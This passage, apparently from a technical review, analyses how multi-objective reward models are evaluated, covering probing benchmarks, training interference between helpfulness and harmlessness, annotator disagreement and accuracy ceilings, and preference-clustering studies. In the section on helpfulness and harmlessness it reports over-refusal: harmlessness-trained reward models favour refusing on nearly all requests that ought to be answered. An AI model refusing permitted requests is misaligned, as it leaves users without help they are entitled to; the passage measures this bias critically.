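Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in the firefighter simulation and a driving simulation based on 714 road segments in Shanghai. They first checked whether the learned scores ranked trajectories correctly under many different weights. This is a stronger test than measuring accuracy on each value separately, because a value on the wrong scale would cause errors when combined with the others. On 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, the rankings matched 98.7% to 99.5% of the time for the firefighter and 100% for the driver. The team treated gaps of up to 0.04 as ties.

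The network designs also helped fix the scale. The firefighter network could output only numbers between −1 and 1, the range of the true rewards, and the driving network's feature weights had to sum to one. The results therefore don't show that the labels alone would be enough to fix the scale.

The team then inferred each agent's weights from its behaviour. Their algorithm starts with a guess, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts the weights until the simulated agent takes each action in each state as often as the real one. It used exact frequencies computed from the real agent's policy, whereas someone observing people would have to estimate the frequencies from a limited number of trips.

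For the firefighter, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the combined score ranked over 99% of pairs correctly. For the driver, the algorithm reproduced the agent's choice of routes except in ties, but some of the weights were wrong. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Accuracy on random pairs |
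|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm gives it about 15% of the total weight. In the simulation, roads that take less fuel also tend to take less time, so the algorithm can move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the best route. Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this error. It is 98.3% in both the second and fourth rows, although the average weights are nearly right in the fourth and off by up to 0.15 in the second.

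The wrong weights would matter if fuel and time no longer rose and fell together, as might happen if drivers switched to a different kind of car. Suppose a route saves one unit of time, uses four extra units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver in the first row would take it, because the time saved is worth 0.67 and the extra fuel has no effect on their choice. Under the learned weights, the time saved is worth 0.447 and the extra fuel −0.592, so the prediction would be that the driver rejects the route.

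### When one score can stand in for another

Correlation between objectives also makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned a particular one, because a score that tracks only correctness can still have high accuracy on helpfulness labels.

Suppose people label 100 pairs for helpfulness and correctness, and the two labels agree on 80 of them. Model 1 has a separate score for each objective, and each score matches its own label on 90% of both the agreeing and the conflicting pairs. Model 2 uses a single score for both objectives. That score matches both labels on all 80 agreeing pairs. On the 20 conflicting pairs, it matches the helpfulness label on 10 and the correctness label on the other 10.

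| Score | Helpfulness labels | Correctness labels | Helpfulness labels, conflicting pairs | Correctness labels, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, helpfulness | 90% | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Model 1, correctness | 74% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Model 2, either score | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Both models have 90% accuracy on each objective, but they differ in how often each score matches the other objective's labels. A perfect helpfulness score would match 80% of the correctness labels, because that is how often the two labels agree. Model 2's helpfulness score matches 90%, which suggests that it isn't specific to helpfulness.

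A tester can calculate these cross-accuracies even when each pair is labelled for only one objective, by using the helpfulness score to predict the harmlessness labels. But unless some pairs have both labels, the tester won't know how often the two labels agree, so a high cross-accuracy is harder to interpret.

The conflicting pairs give the clearest result, but strongly correlated objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, have few of them. If 5% of 1,000 pairs conflict, there are only 50 to test on, and a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. Collecting pairs that conflict, as *Multi-Crit* does, is much more efficient than labelling a larger random sample.

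### Reading objectives from a model's internal representation

Most reward models output a single score, so a tester can't check separate scores for helpfulness or verbosity. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead examine the network's representation of the prompt and answer, a long list of numbers whose weighted sum is the score. They freeze the network and train a small linear classifier to predict, from the representation, how people rated the answer on a quality such as helpfulness. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about that quality.

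Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six qualities. The labels for harmlessness come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and those for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. Each quality has between 9,829 and 14,735 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The easy version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between. The classifier labels one answer at a time, so its accuracy isn't pairwise accuracy and the chance level isn't necessarily 50%.

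The table shows accuracy on the hard version for four of the 16 models in the main results.

| Quality | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | Tulu-2-DPO-13B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 87.3% | 79.8% | 70.1% | 45.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.8% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 51.5% | 47.0% | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| Coherence | 68.6% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 21.5% |
| Complexity | 59.6% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 38.2% |
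| Verbosity | 63.0% | 65.3% | 66.6% | 62.1% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 66.1% | 63.6% | 44.4% |

No model ranks high on every quality. GPM has the best average and leads on harmlessness and correctness, but six models beat it on coherence. Tulu leads on complexity and verbosity but is well behind on harmlessness. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may not cover some qualities well, or that current training methods may not balance them well. Some of the differences in rank are probably noise, since an accuracy of 70% on 1,038 answers has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

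The results on the easy version are harder to trust, because some classifiers seem to have given every answer the same label. RM-Gemma-2B gets 54.5% for harmlessness on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard one. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if 54.5% of the test answers were harmful and the classifier called every answer harmful in the easy version and harmless in the hard one. Five of the 16 models also get exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, which is probably the share of answers in the larger class.

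If so, a classifier can do well on the easy version without using the representation. RM-Gemma-2B averages 74.4% on the easy version, higher than four of the five baseline reward models and about five points below the top result of 79.6%. Reporting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label would show how much of each result comes from the model.

### Information that doesn't affect the score

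Even a very accurate classifier doesn't show that the reward model uses the information the classifier found. In a made-up model, the representation has two numbers, one for helpfulness and one for verbosity, and the score is 1 × helpfulness + 0 × verbosity. A classifier could read verbosity perfectly even though it has no effect on the score. Real representations have thousands of numbers, and much of their information presumably comes from the language model that the developers started with.

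The objection also applies to reward models with several outputs. MRMBench trains its own classifier on the reward model's representation and does not use the outputs that the developers trained. A model could therefore do well on harmlessness in MRMBench even if its own harmlessness score were useless.

Huo and colleagues also propose a way to identify which qualities a particular score relies on. They group the representations of labelled answers into clusters for each quality, then measure the distance from a new answer's representation to each cluster's centre. They interpret a short distance to a harmlessness cluster as a sign that the score depends more on harmlessness. But a short distance shows only that the new answer resembles the answers in that cluster, not that the score would change if the answer became more or less harmful.

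In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared what can be read from a reward model with what changes its score, using ArmoRM and the single-output Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. One measure, attribution, is how much each of a network's 64 components adds directly to the final score. The other, patching, replaces a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and records how much the score changes.

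Attribution was a poor guide to cause in both models. The average rank correlation between components' direct contributions and their effects when patched was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair, Skywork's last layer had the largest direct contribution but almost no effect when patched, while components in the first layers had large effects. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component, but nothing downstream can replace what an early one provides.

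These correlations come from one preference pair per quality in each model, so the exact figures mean little. The experiment also tests components rather than classifiers like those in MRMBench. Still, it shows that measures of what a reward model contains can identify very different parts of the model from measures of what drives its score.

A more direct test is to change one quality and measure how the score changes. Nadaf did this inside the network by finding a direction in the representation for each of six concepts, then adding a multiple of that direction. In Skywork, one unit of "agreement" raised the score by about 1.00, one unit of verbosity by 0.91 and one unit of helpfulness by 0.85. Verbosity therefore affected the score about as much as helpfulness did. In ArmoRM, all the effects were below 0.01, partly because its scores are on a much smaller scale.

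Testers can do something similar without access to the network. They could insert a factual error into an answer without changing its length or tone. The correctness score should fall, and the verbosity score should stay about the same. If every score falls together, they probably all reflect one general measure of quality.

### One score trained on helpfulness and harmlessness

Objectives can also interfere with one another during training, and Tanwar and Atanasova's 54 small single-score models show how much. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind each model trained on, averaged over three training runs.

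| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The mixed models do worse in every row, but among the SmolLM2 models the gap shrinks from about six points for the smallest to about one point for the largest. Limited capacity could explain this. The two halves of the data don't strictly contradict each other, because a large enough model can learn from the prompt whether to favour a refusal or a full answer. GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, since its large version has a wider gap than its medium one.

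On outside benchmarks, the mixed models lost much of what the harmlessness models had learned. They ranked a refusal first on 42% of dangerous requests, compared with 96% for the harmlessness models. However, the harmlessness models reach that 96% by favouring refusals, as described earlier, while the helpfulness models favour answering. XSTest and RM-Bench show both biases because they include requests a chatbot should refuse and requests it should answer.

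| Training data | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Mean | RM-Bench, should refuse | RM-Bench, should answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% | 97.4% | 11.6% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 70.9% |

Each specialised model is therefore close to chance on average. The mixed models are about 20 points better and, although they do worse than a specialist on its own task, only they have learned much about when to refuse.

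Similar habits may explain the models' results on instruction following. On adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks good on the surface, the harmlessness models got 74% right and the helpfulness models got 23%. On an ordinary set of instruction-following pairs, the harmlessness models got only 16% right and the helpfulness models got 96%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers, but the harmlessness models may just prefer the less forthcoming answer, which happens to be the better one in the adversarial pairs.

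The same habits complicate the study's retention measure, which is the share of the specialists' correct answers that the mixed model also gets right. If two specialists have opposite habits, one of them will be right on almost every pair, so retention will be close to the mixed model's accuracy. On one set of adversarial pairs, retention was 24% and the mixed models' accuracy was 21%.

### Evidence from individual neurons

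Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause of the interference inside the networks. For each specialised model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on its own kind of data. Of all the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness, about 50% were selected for both, compared with about 30% under random selection from the same layers.

They then set the selected neurons to zero. The harmlessness models lost 12 points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness models lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. The team takes this as evidence that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

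The models' scores may simply have become more random, which would explain much of the pattern. The helpfulness models started with an accuracy of only 0.2% on dangerous requests, so almost any damage that made their scores more random would raise it. An increase from so far below chance doesn't show that the models became better at judging harm. Most of the changes on the other tests were also towards chance.

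Switching off neurons in the mixed models gives clearer evidence that the shared neurons are important. Switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

To test whether the shared neurons hold conflicting information, the team copied these neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. Each test scored +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and 0.38 for random neurons, which supports the idea that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and 0.09, which is little evidence of conflict.

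### Training on overall labels and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues found that training one network on both kinds of data improved its overall score and attribute scores. The table shows how the mean of the attribute scores performed on tests with overall labels, after training on ratings alone and after joint training.

| Base model | Overall labels and ratings | RewardBench, ratings alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings alone | RM-Bench, joint |
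|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 50.6% | 63.6% | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 55.8% | 65.4% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 80.7% | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 79.9% | 52.0% | 64.4% |

The overall score also improved with joint training. With Gemma 2B, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.8% with the larger datasets and from 64.2% to 71.0% with the smaller ones. But in the third row, accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat category fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

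Part of the improvement probably comes from having more data, since the jointly trained model learns from both datasets, while each comparison model in the table learns only from ratings. The results therefore don't isolate the benefit of combining two kinds of objective. The extra data doesn't make the method less useful, because overall labels are cheap.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the mean attribute score. The most important assumption is that the ratings, taken together, don't conflict with the overall preferences. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where better answers usually have higher ratings. It is less likely to hold for helpfulness and harmlessness on dangerous requests, where the preferred answer may be much less helpful. The guarantee covers only the mean, so one attribute can score badly if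 the others make up for it.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Tanwar and Atanasova trained a single score on objectives that often favour opposite behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of data its own output, and their two kinds of data mostly favour the same answers. Zhang and colleagues also used larger models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with at most 1.7 billion in Tanwar and Atanasova's study.

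The two studies also tested different things. Tanwar and Atanasova tested helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a decline in either one was visible. Zhang and colleagues compared the average of the attribute scores with overall labels, so they don't show whether the correctness score became better at judging correctness. If joint training had pulled every attribute score towards overall quality, the average would have improved on this test while the scores became more similar. The squared-error loss works against this by fitting each score to ratings of its own attribute. Comparing each score with held-out ratings for every attribute would show whether that is enough.

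Neither study compared specialised models with a single network that has separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. That comparison would help show whether the interference comes from combining the two objectives into one score or from training them on the same network.

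## What does accuracy measure when people disagree?

A reward model that gives everyone the same scores can put only one answer first. If people disagree about a pair, the model will match some of their labels and miss the rest, however good it is. Let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer, and suppose that p is the same for every pair. If a tester compares the model with one randomly chosen person's label, the best possible model picks the popular answer every time and is right with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree if both prefer the popular answer or both prefer the other one, which happens with probability

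p² + (1 − p)².

If 80% of people prefer the same response in each pair (p = 0.8), two people agree on 68% of pairs (0.64 + 0.04). The best model matches 80% of labels because it always picks the majority's choice, while a randomly chosen person picks the minority's a fifth of the time. A model's accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement rate between annotators. The difference between the highest possible accuracy and the agreement rate is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.75, where a model can reach 75% accuracy and people agree on 62.5% of pairs.

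### Estimating the ceiling from agreement

Testers usually know how often annotators agree, not p. If A is the agreement rate, solving for p gives

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

The formula gives the highest possible ceiling, and the true ceiling can be lower because some pairs are more contested than others. Suppose everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 64%. Two people still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but the best possible model is also right only 68% of the time, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. The true ceiling lies somewhere between the agreement rate A and the formula's answer.

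If there were no ties, the agreement rates among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers would put the ceiling on accuracy between 69% and 81% for helpfulness, 67% and 79% for safety, and 62% and 74% for overall preference. A model's scalarised accuracy could therefore be several percentage points lower than its accuracy on each objective, even with the best possible single set of weights.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites agreement rates of 60% to 75% between annotators and concludes that at least 25% of the labels in preference datasets are noise. This treats the rate at which two annotators disagree as the rate at which a single annotator is wrong. If annotators agree 75% of the time and every pair is equally contested, only about 15% of labels go against the majority, and the agreement rate doesn't show that those labels are mistakes. Quan also found that annotators agreed more when they judged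 texts on single criteria, such as readability or logic, than when they gave only an overall preference. Judging the criteria first also raised agreement on the overall preference, so some of the disagreement came from how the task was set up.

Ceilings estimated from real labels can be very uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tried several estimators on labels for emotion, irony and offensiveness, and the results depended heavily on the choice of estimator. Its firmest conclusion for one emotion dataset was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. Few datasets have enough labels per pair to measure p directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimate from m annotators as p(1 − p)/m. With four annotators and p = 0.8, the standard error is 20 points, which is too large to distinguish an 80–20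 split from a 60–40 one.

### What majority labels hide

Many datasets have several people label each pair and keep only the majority vote. This raises measured accuracy without changing the model. The table shows how often the best possible model matches the label, assuming the same share of people prefer the popular answer on every pair.

| Share preferring the popular answer | Two people agree | Accuracy on one person's label | On a majority of three | On a majority of five |
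|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

With enough annotators, accuracy approaches 100% in every row. In the third row, a fifth of people would still prefer the other answer on each pair, but the test no longer contains their labels.

It also matters whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose a model always picks the answer that 80 people out of 100 prefer. If a different 20 people disagree each time, the model is right about 80% of the time for everyone. If the same 20 people always disagree, it is right every time for 80 people and never for the other 20. Accuracy is 100% on majority labels and 80% on individual labels in both cases, so a tester needs to know who gave each label to tell the two cases apart.

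Majority votes on several objectives can produce a set of judgements that nobody holds. Suppose three people compare answers A and B on helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity. Each prefers A on two objectives and B on the other, which is clarity for the first person, harmlessness for the second and helpfulness for the third. The majority therefore prefers A on all three objectives. A model that also prefers A on all three has a joint accuracy of 100% against the majority labels but 0% against each person's own labels.

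### Why people disagree

Majority labels would be a sensible way to remove disagreement if it were only random error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) examines why annotators disagree in two datasets made up mainly of real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including contested pairs that its public version leaves out.

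One research team counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. These shares depend on the number of annotators as well as on the answers. If 80% of people prefer the popular answer on every pair, two annotators will disagree on 32% of pairs, and a group of four will be split on 59%.

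The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
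| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53, so people would understandably differ over which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve individual tastes or unclear prompts.

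This is good evidence that most of the disagreements have an understandable cause, but it comes from researchers reading the answers rather than annotators explaining their choices. Two answers may differ in length even if length wasn't why anyone chose between them. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 and 0.58).

Accuracy barely distinguishes a reward model that can recognise contested pairs from one that can't. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them against every annotator's label. They also used AUROC to measure how well each model identified pairs that strongly divided annotators. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model,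 a smaller gap between the scores of the two responses counts as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

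The model in the last row predicts both an answer's average score and how much people's opinions of the answer vary. Its accuracy is within 0.1 points of the majority-label model's, but only this model does better than chance at finding divided pairs. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak, so a developer could use such a model to flag some divided pairs for further labelling, but it would miss many of them.

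Prompted AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 76.0% of pairs where annotators strongly disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed, although a tie would often have been the better verdict when they disagreed.

Later work has continued to predict variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, so the model can distinguish a 3–1 vote from a 4–0 vote. It uses data from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

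### When one person gives two answers

People's choices can be unstable for understandable reasons. Someone who finds two answers equally good may pick the longer one today and the shorter one next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check for such instability before they model disagreement as a difference in values. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever was most noticeable.

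In a test on two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Majority labels can therefore depend heavily on who takes part. These changes don't show that the remaining labels are more accurate, because removing annotators can also remove a point of view, and removing any annotators will flip some close votes.

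A more direct check is to ask the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

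The formula for agreement between two people also works for one person on two occasions. If people repeat their own choice 68% of the time, even a model built for one person could match that person's next choice at most about 80% of the time. The 68% comes from ten people and 75 pairs, so its uncertainty is at least ±11 points.

In this small study, people agreed with themselves about as often as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the same pattern held within one dataset, a personalised model would have little to learn, because people would differ from one another no more than each person differs from one day to the next. To show that people have different stable preferences, a tester needs to measure both rates and find that people agree with themselves clearly more often than with one another.

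### Measuring a society's values

Some disagreement may come from people weighing the same objectives differently. If one train is faster and another is cheaper, a traveller who cares mostly about time may choose the first, while one who cares mostly about money may choose the second. A single set of weights can't predict both choices, but one model with a separate set of weights for each traveller can.

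Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well such a model fits a group of people, which they call a society. As in their study of individual agents, everyone shares one score for each value, but here each person belongs to a group whose members all have the same weights. Let J be the number of people, and let dⱼ be the discordance (the share ranked differently) on person j's pairs. For value i,

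coherence = 1 − (1/J) Σⱼ dⱼ(score for value i, j's labels for value i).

The coherence of the whole grounding (what each value means in the domain) is the average over the values. Representativeness applies the same calculation to people's overall choices:

representativeness = 1 − (1/J) Σⱼ dⱼ(combined score under the weights of j's group, j's overall choices).

Coherence is equivalent to other reward models' accuracy on each objective, and representativeness is equivalent to their scalarised accuracy. Both are averages grouped by person, so every person counts equally.

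Conciseness measures how different the groups are. For each two groups, the tester calculates how often their combined scores rank a pair of options differently, and then takes the smallest result:

conciseness = min over groups l ≠ l′ of (1/J) Σⱼ dⱼ(combined score under l's weights, combined score under l′'s weights).

If two groups' weights produce the same choices on every pair, conciseness is zero and one of the groups is redundant. Conciseness can be as high as 1 with two groups, but with three it can't exceed about 0.67 if there are no ties, because at least two of the three must favour the same option in any pair. If conciseness falls when the tester adds a group, the fall may therefore be partly due to a lower maximum.

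The team combines the last two measures into a version of the Dunn index, a standard way to judge how well data divide into clusters:

index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

### Why coherence assumes a shared meaning

Coherence compares everyone's labels with the same score, so it can reach 100% only if people agree on what each value means. Suppose 70% of travellers judge comfort by the number of changes and 30% by how often the trains run. On pairs where the two criteria favour different routes, no comfort score can match more than 70% of the labels. So low coherence could mean that the model learned comfort badly or that people don't share one idea of comfort.

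Comparing people's weights requires assuming that they mean the same thing by each value. If two people both give comfort a weight of 0.5 but mean different things by it, the equal weights don't show that they care equally about the same thing. In their later work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that people nearly agree on what values mean in many domains, such as medicine, while surveys across countries show that people differ widely in how much each value matters to them. They look for groups because they expect people who share a culture to have similar weights. In their earlier paper, they concede that the assumption of shared meaning may fail in multicultural societies.

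Annotators may also disagree about what an objective means when they judge chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking annotators to repeat their judgements wouldn't reveal this, since each could be perfectly consistent. A model that assumes a shared meaning has to account for the resulting differences in overall choices by giving each annotator different weights on the objectives.

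### The Swiss train-route study

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the approach in July 2025 on an older survey of 388 people in Switzerland. Each person made nine choices between two train routes, 3,492 in total. The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). It also recorded people's income, whether they had a car and the purpose of their trip, but the model did not use this information in training.

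The team assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Nobody had asked the travellers which route was better on each value, so the team derived labels from the route features. It labelled the faster route more time-efficient, the cheaper route more cost-efficient, and a route more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where neither route met both conditions, comfort had no label and the model could rank the routes either way on that value.

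Coherence was 100% for all three values, which shows only that a neural network learned simple rules about four input numbers. The team applied the same rules to everyone, so the data could not contain disagreement about what comfort means. The study therefore can't test the assumption of a shared meaning.

With one set of weights for everyone, representativeness was 80.7%, and comfort had nearly all the weight (0.99). The researchers suggest that the model may have fitted the comfort score to people's choices in the 28% of cases where comfort was undefined. In those cases the score could reflect time, cost or anything else that helped to predict choices. Comfort probably still mattered. If the comfort score alone decided the ranking, people must have chosen the more comfortable route in about 73% of the other cases, even if the score was right in every undefined one. But the weight doesn't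 show that travellers were indifferent to time and money, especially as weights depend on the scale of each score.

The team also trained versions of the model with different limits on what the scores could mean.

| Training method | Groups | Representativeness | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the value scores first, then the weights | 1 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Fit both together, enforcing the value labels | 1 | 80.7% | 100% |
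| Fit both together, enforcing the value labels | 3 | 84.5% | 100% |
| Fit both together, enforcing the labels weakly | 3 | 86.4% | 87% |
| Fit both together, enforcing the labels weakly | 1 | 89.5% | 83% |
| Ignore the values and fit only overall choices | 1 | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

Letting the scores drift from the value labels raised representativeness by 8.8 points with one group, while dividing people into three groups raised it by only 3.8 points. The researchers conclude from the last row that people's choices are too complicated for a weighted sum of simple values, and that their method gives up some accuracy to gain an explanation.

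Another possibility is that the model in the last row memorised the choices. The paper doesn't mention holding any choices back for testing, and going by the layer sizes, the network has about 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices. If 96.4% were the accuracy on new choices, one ranking of routes would fit nearly everyone, leaving very little disagreement for the groups to explain.

Assigning people to groups can inflate accuracy in a similar way, because the algorithm puts each person in the group that best fits the same choices it is later tested on. Suppose two sets of weights each predict everyone's choices with 80% accuracy and make independent errors, so that nobody belongs to one group more than the other. Picking whichever set fits a person's nine choices better gives a measured accuracy of about 87%, but accuracy on that person's next choice is still 80%. This could account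 for all the rise from 80.7% to 84.5%. A fairer test would use, say, six choices to assign each person and the other three to measure accuracy.

The people in the three groups differed in ways the model had no access to, which is better evidence that the groups are real. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Group's main value | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Representativeness | On business trips | On shopping trips |
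|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

About 20 people in the time group were travelling on business, compared with the 8 or so expected from the overall rate. The difference is large, and it makes sense that business travellers would pay to save time. The shopping result is much weaker, since 16% of the cost group is only six people, compared with an expected three.

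The paper reports two figures for the conciseness of this solution, 0.429 in its results table and 46.1% in the text, which describes it as the share of preferences under one value system that conflict with those under another. The first appears correct, because 0.429 / (1 − 0.845) is 2.77, which matches the index in the same table, while 0.461 would give 2.97. Even the two most similar groups' weights therefore ranked about 43% of the pairs differently. The maximum for three groups is about 67%, so the groups are well separated.

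The choice of three groups was partly a matter of judgement. The index was highest with two groups, but representativeness was then only 81.5%, barely better than with one group, so the team preferred three.

### Benchmarks of diverse preferences

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, but they supply those preferences in very different ways. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the preference in the prompt. Each of its 1,097 test items starts with a question and four answers that differ in style, such as how formal, concise or technical they are. A language model then writes a new prompt for each answer, designed to make that answer the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

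This design gives no advantage to a model that scores answers by a single standard of quality. Such a model would rank the four answers the same way whatever the stated preference, so it would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best answer exactly 25% of the time.

Each prompt also comes in three phrasings. Ranking consistency is the share of cases where a model ranks the four answers in the same order for all three. The model that ignores the preference would have a perfect consistency score, so consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy.

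| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The first two rows have the highest accuracies among the 24 set-ups that Zhou and Li tested. They are almost equally accurate, but the much larger model's ranking usually changed when the same request was worded differently. Scoring answers separately may have lowered accuracy partly because the benchmark counts tied ratings as errors. A small model that scored answers this way got 43.77% of pairs right, which is below chance.

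AI wrote all of the benchmark's prompts and answers, although people checked a fifth of the items. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can follow a request about style. It has no cases where two people give the same prompt but want different answers, which is the kind of disagreement that limits how accurate a reward model can be.

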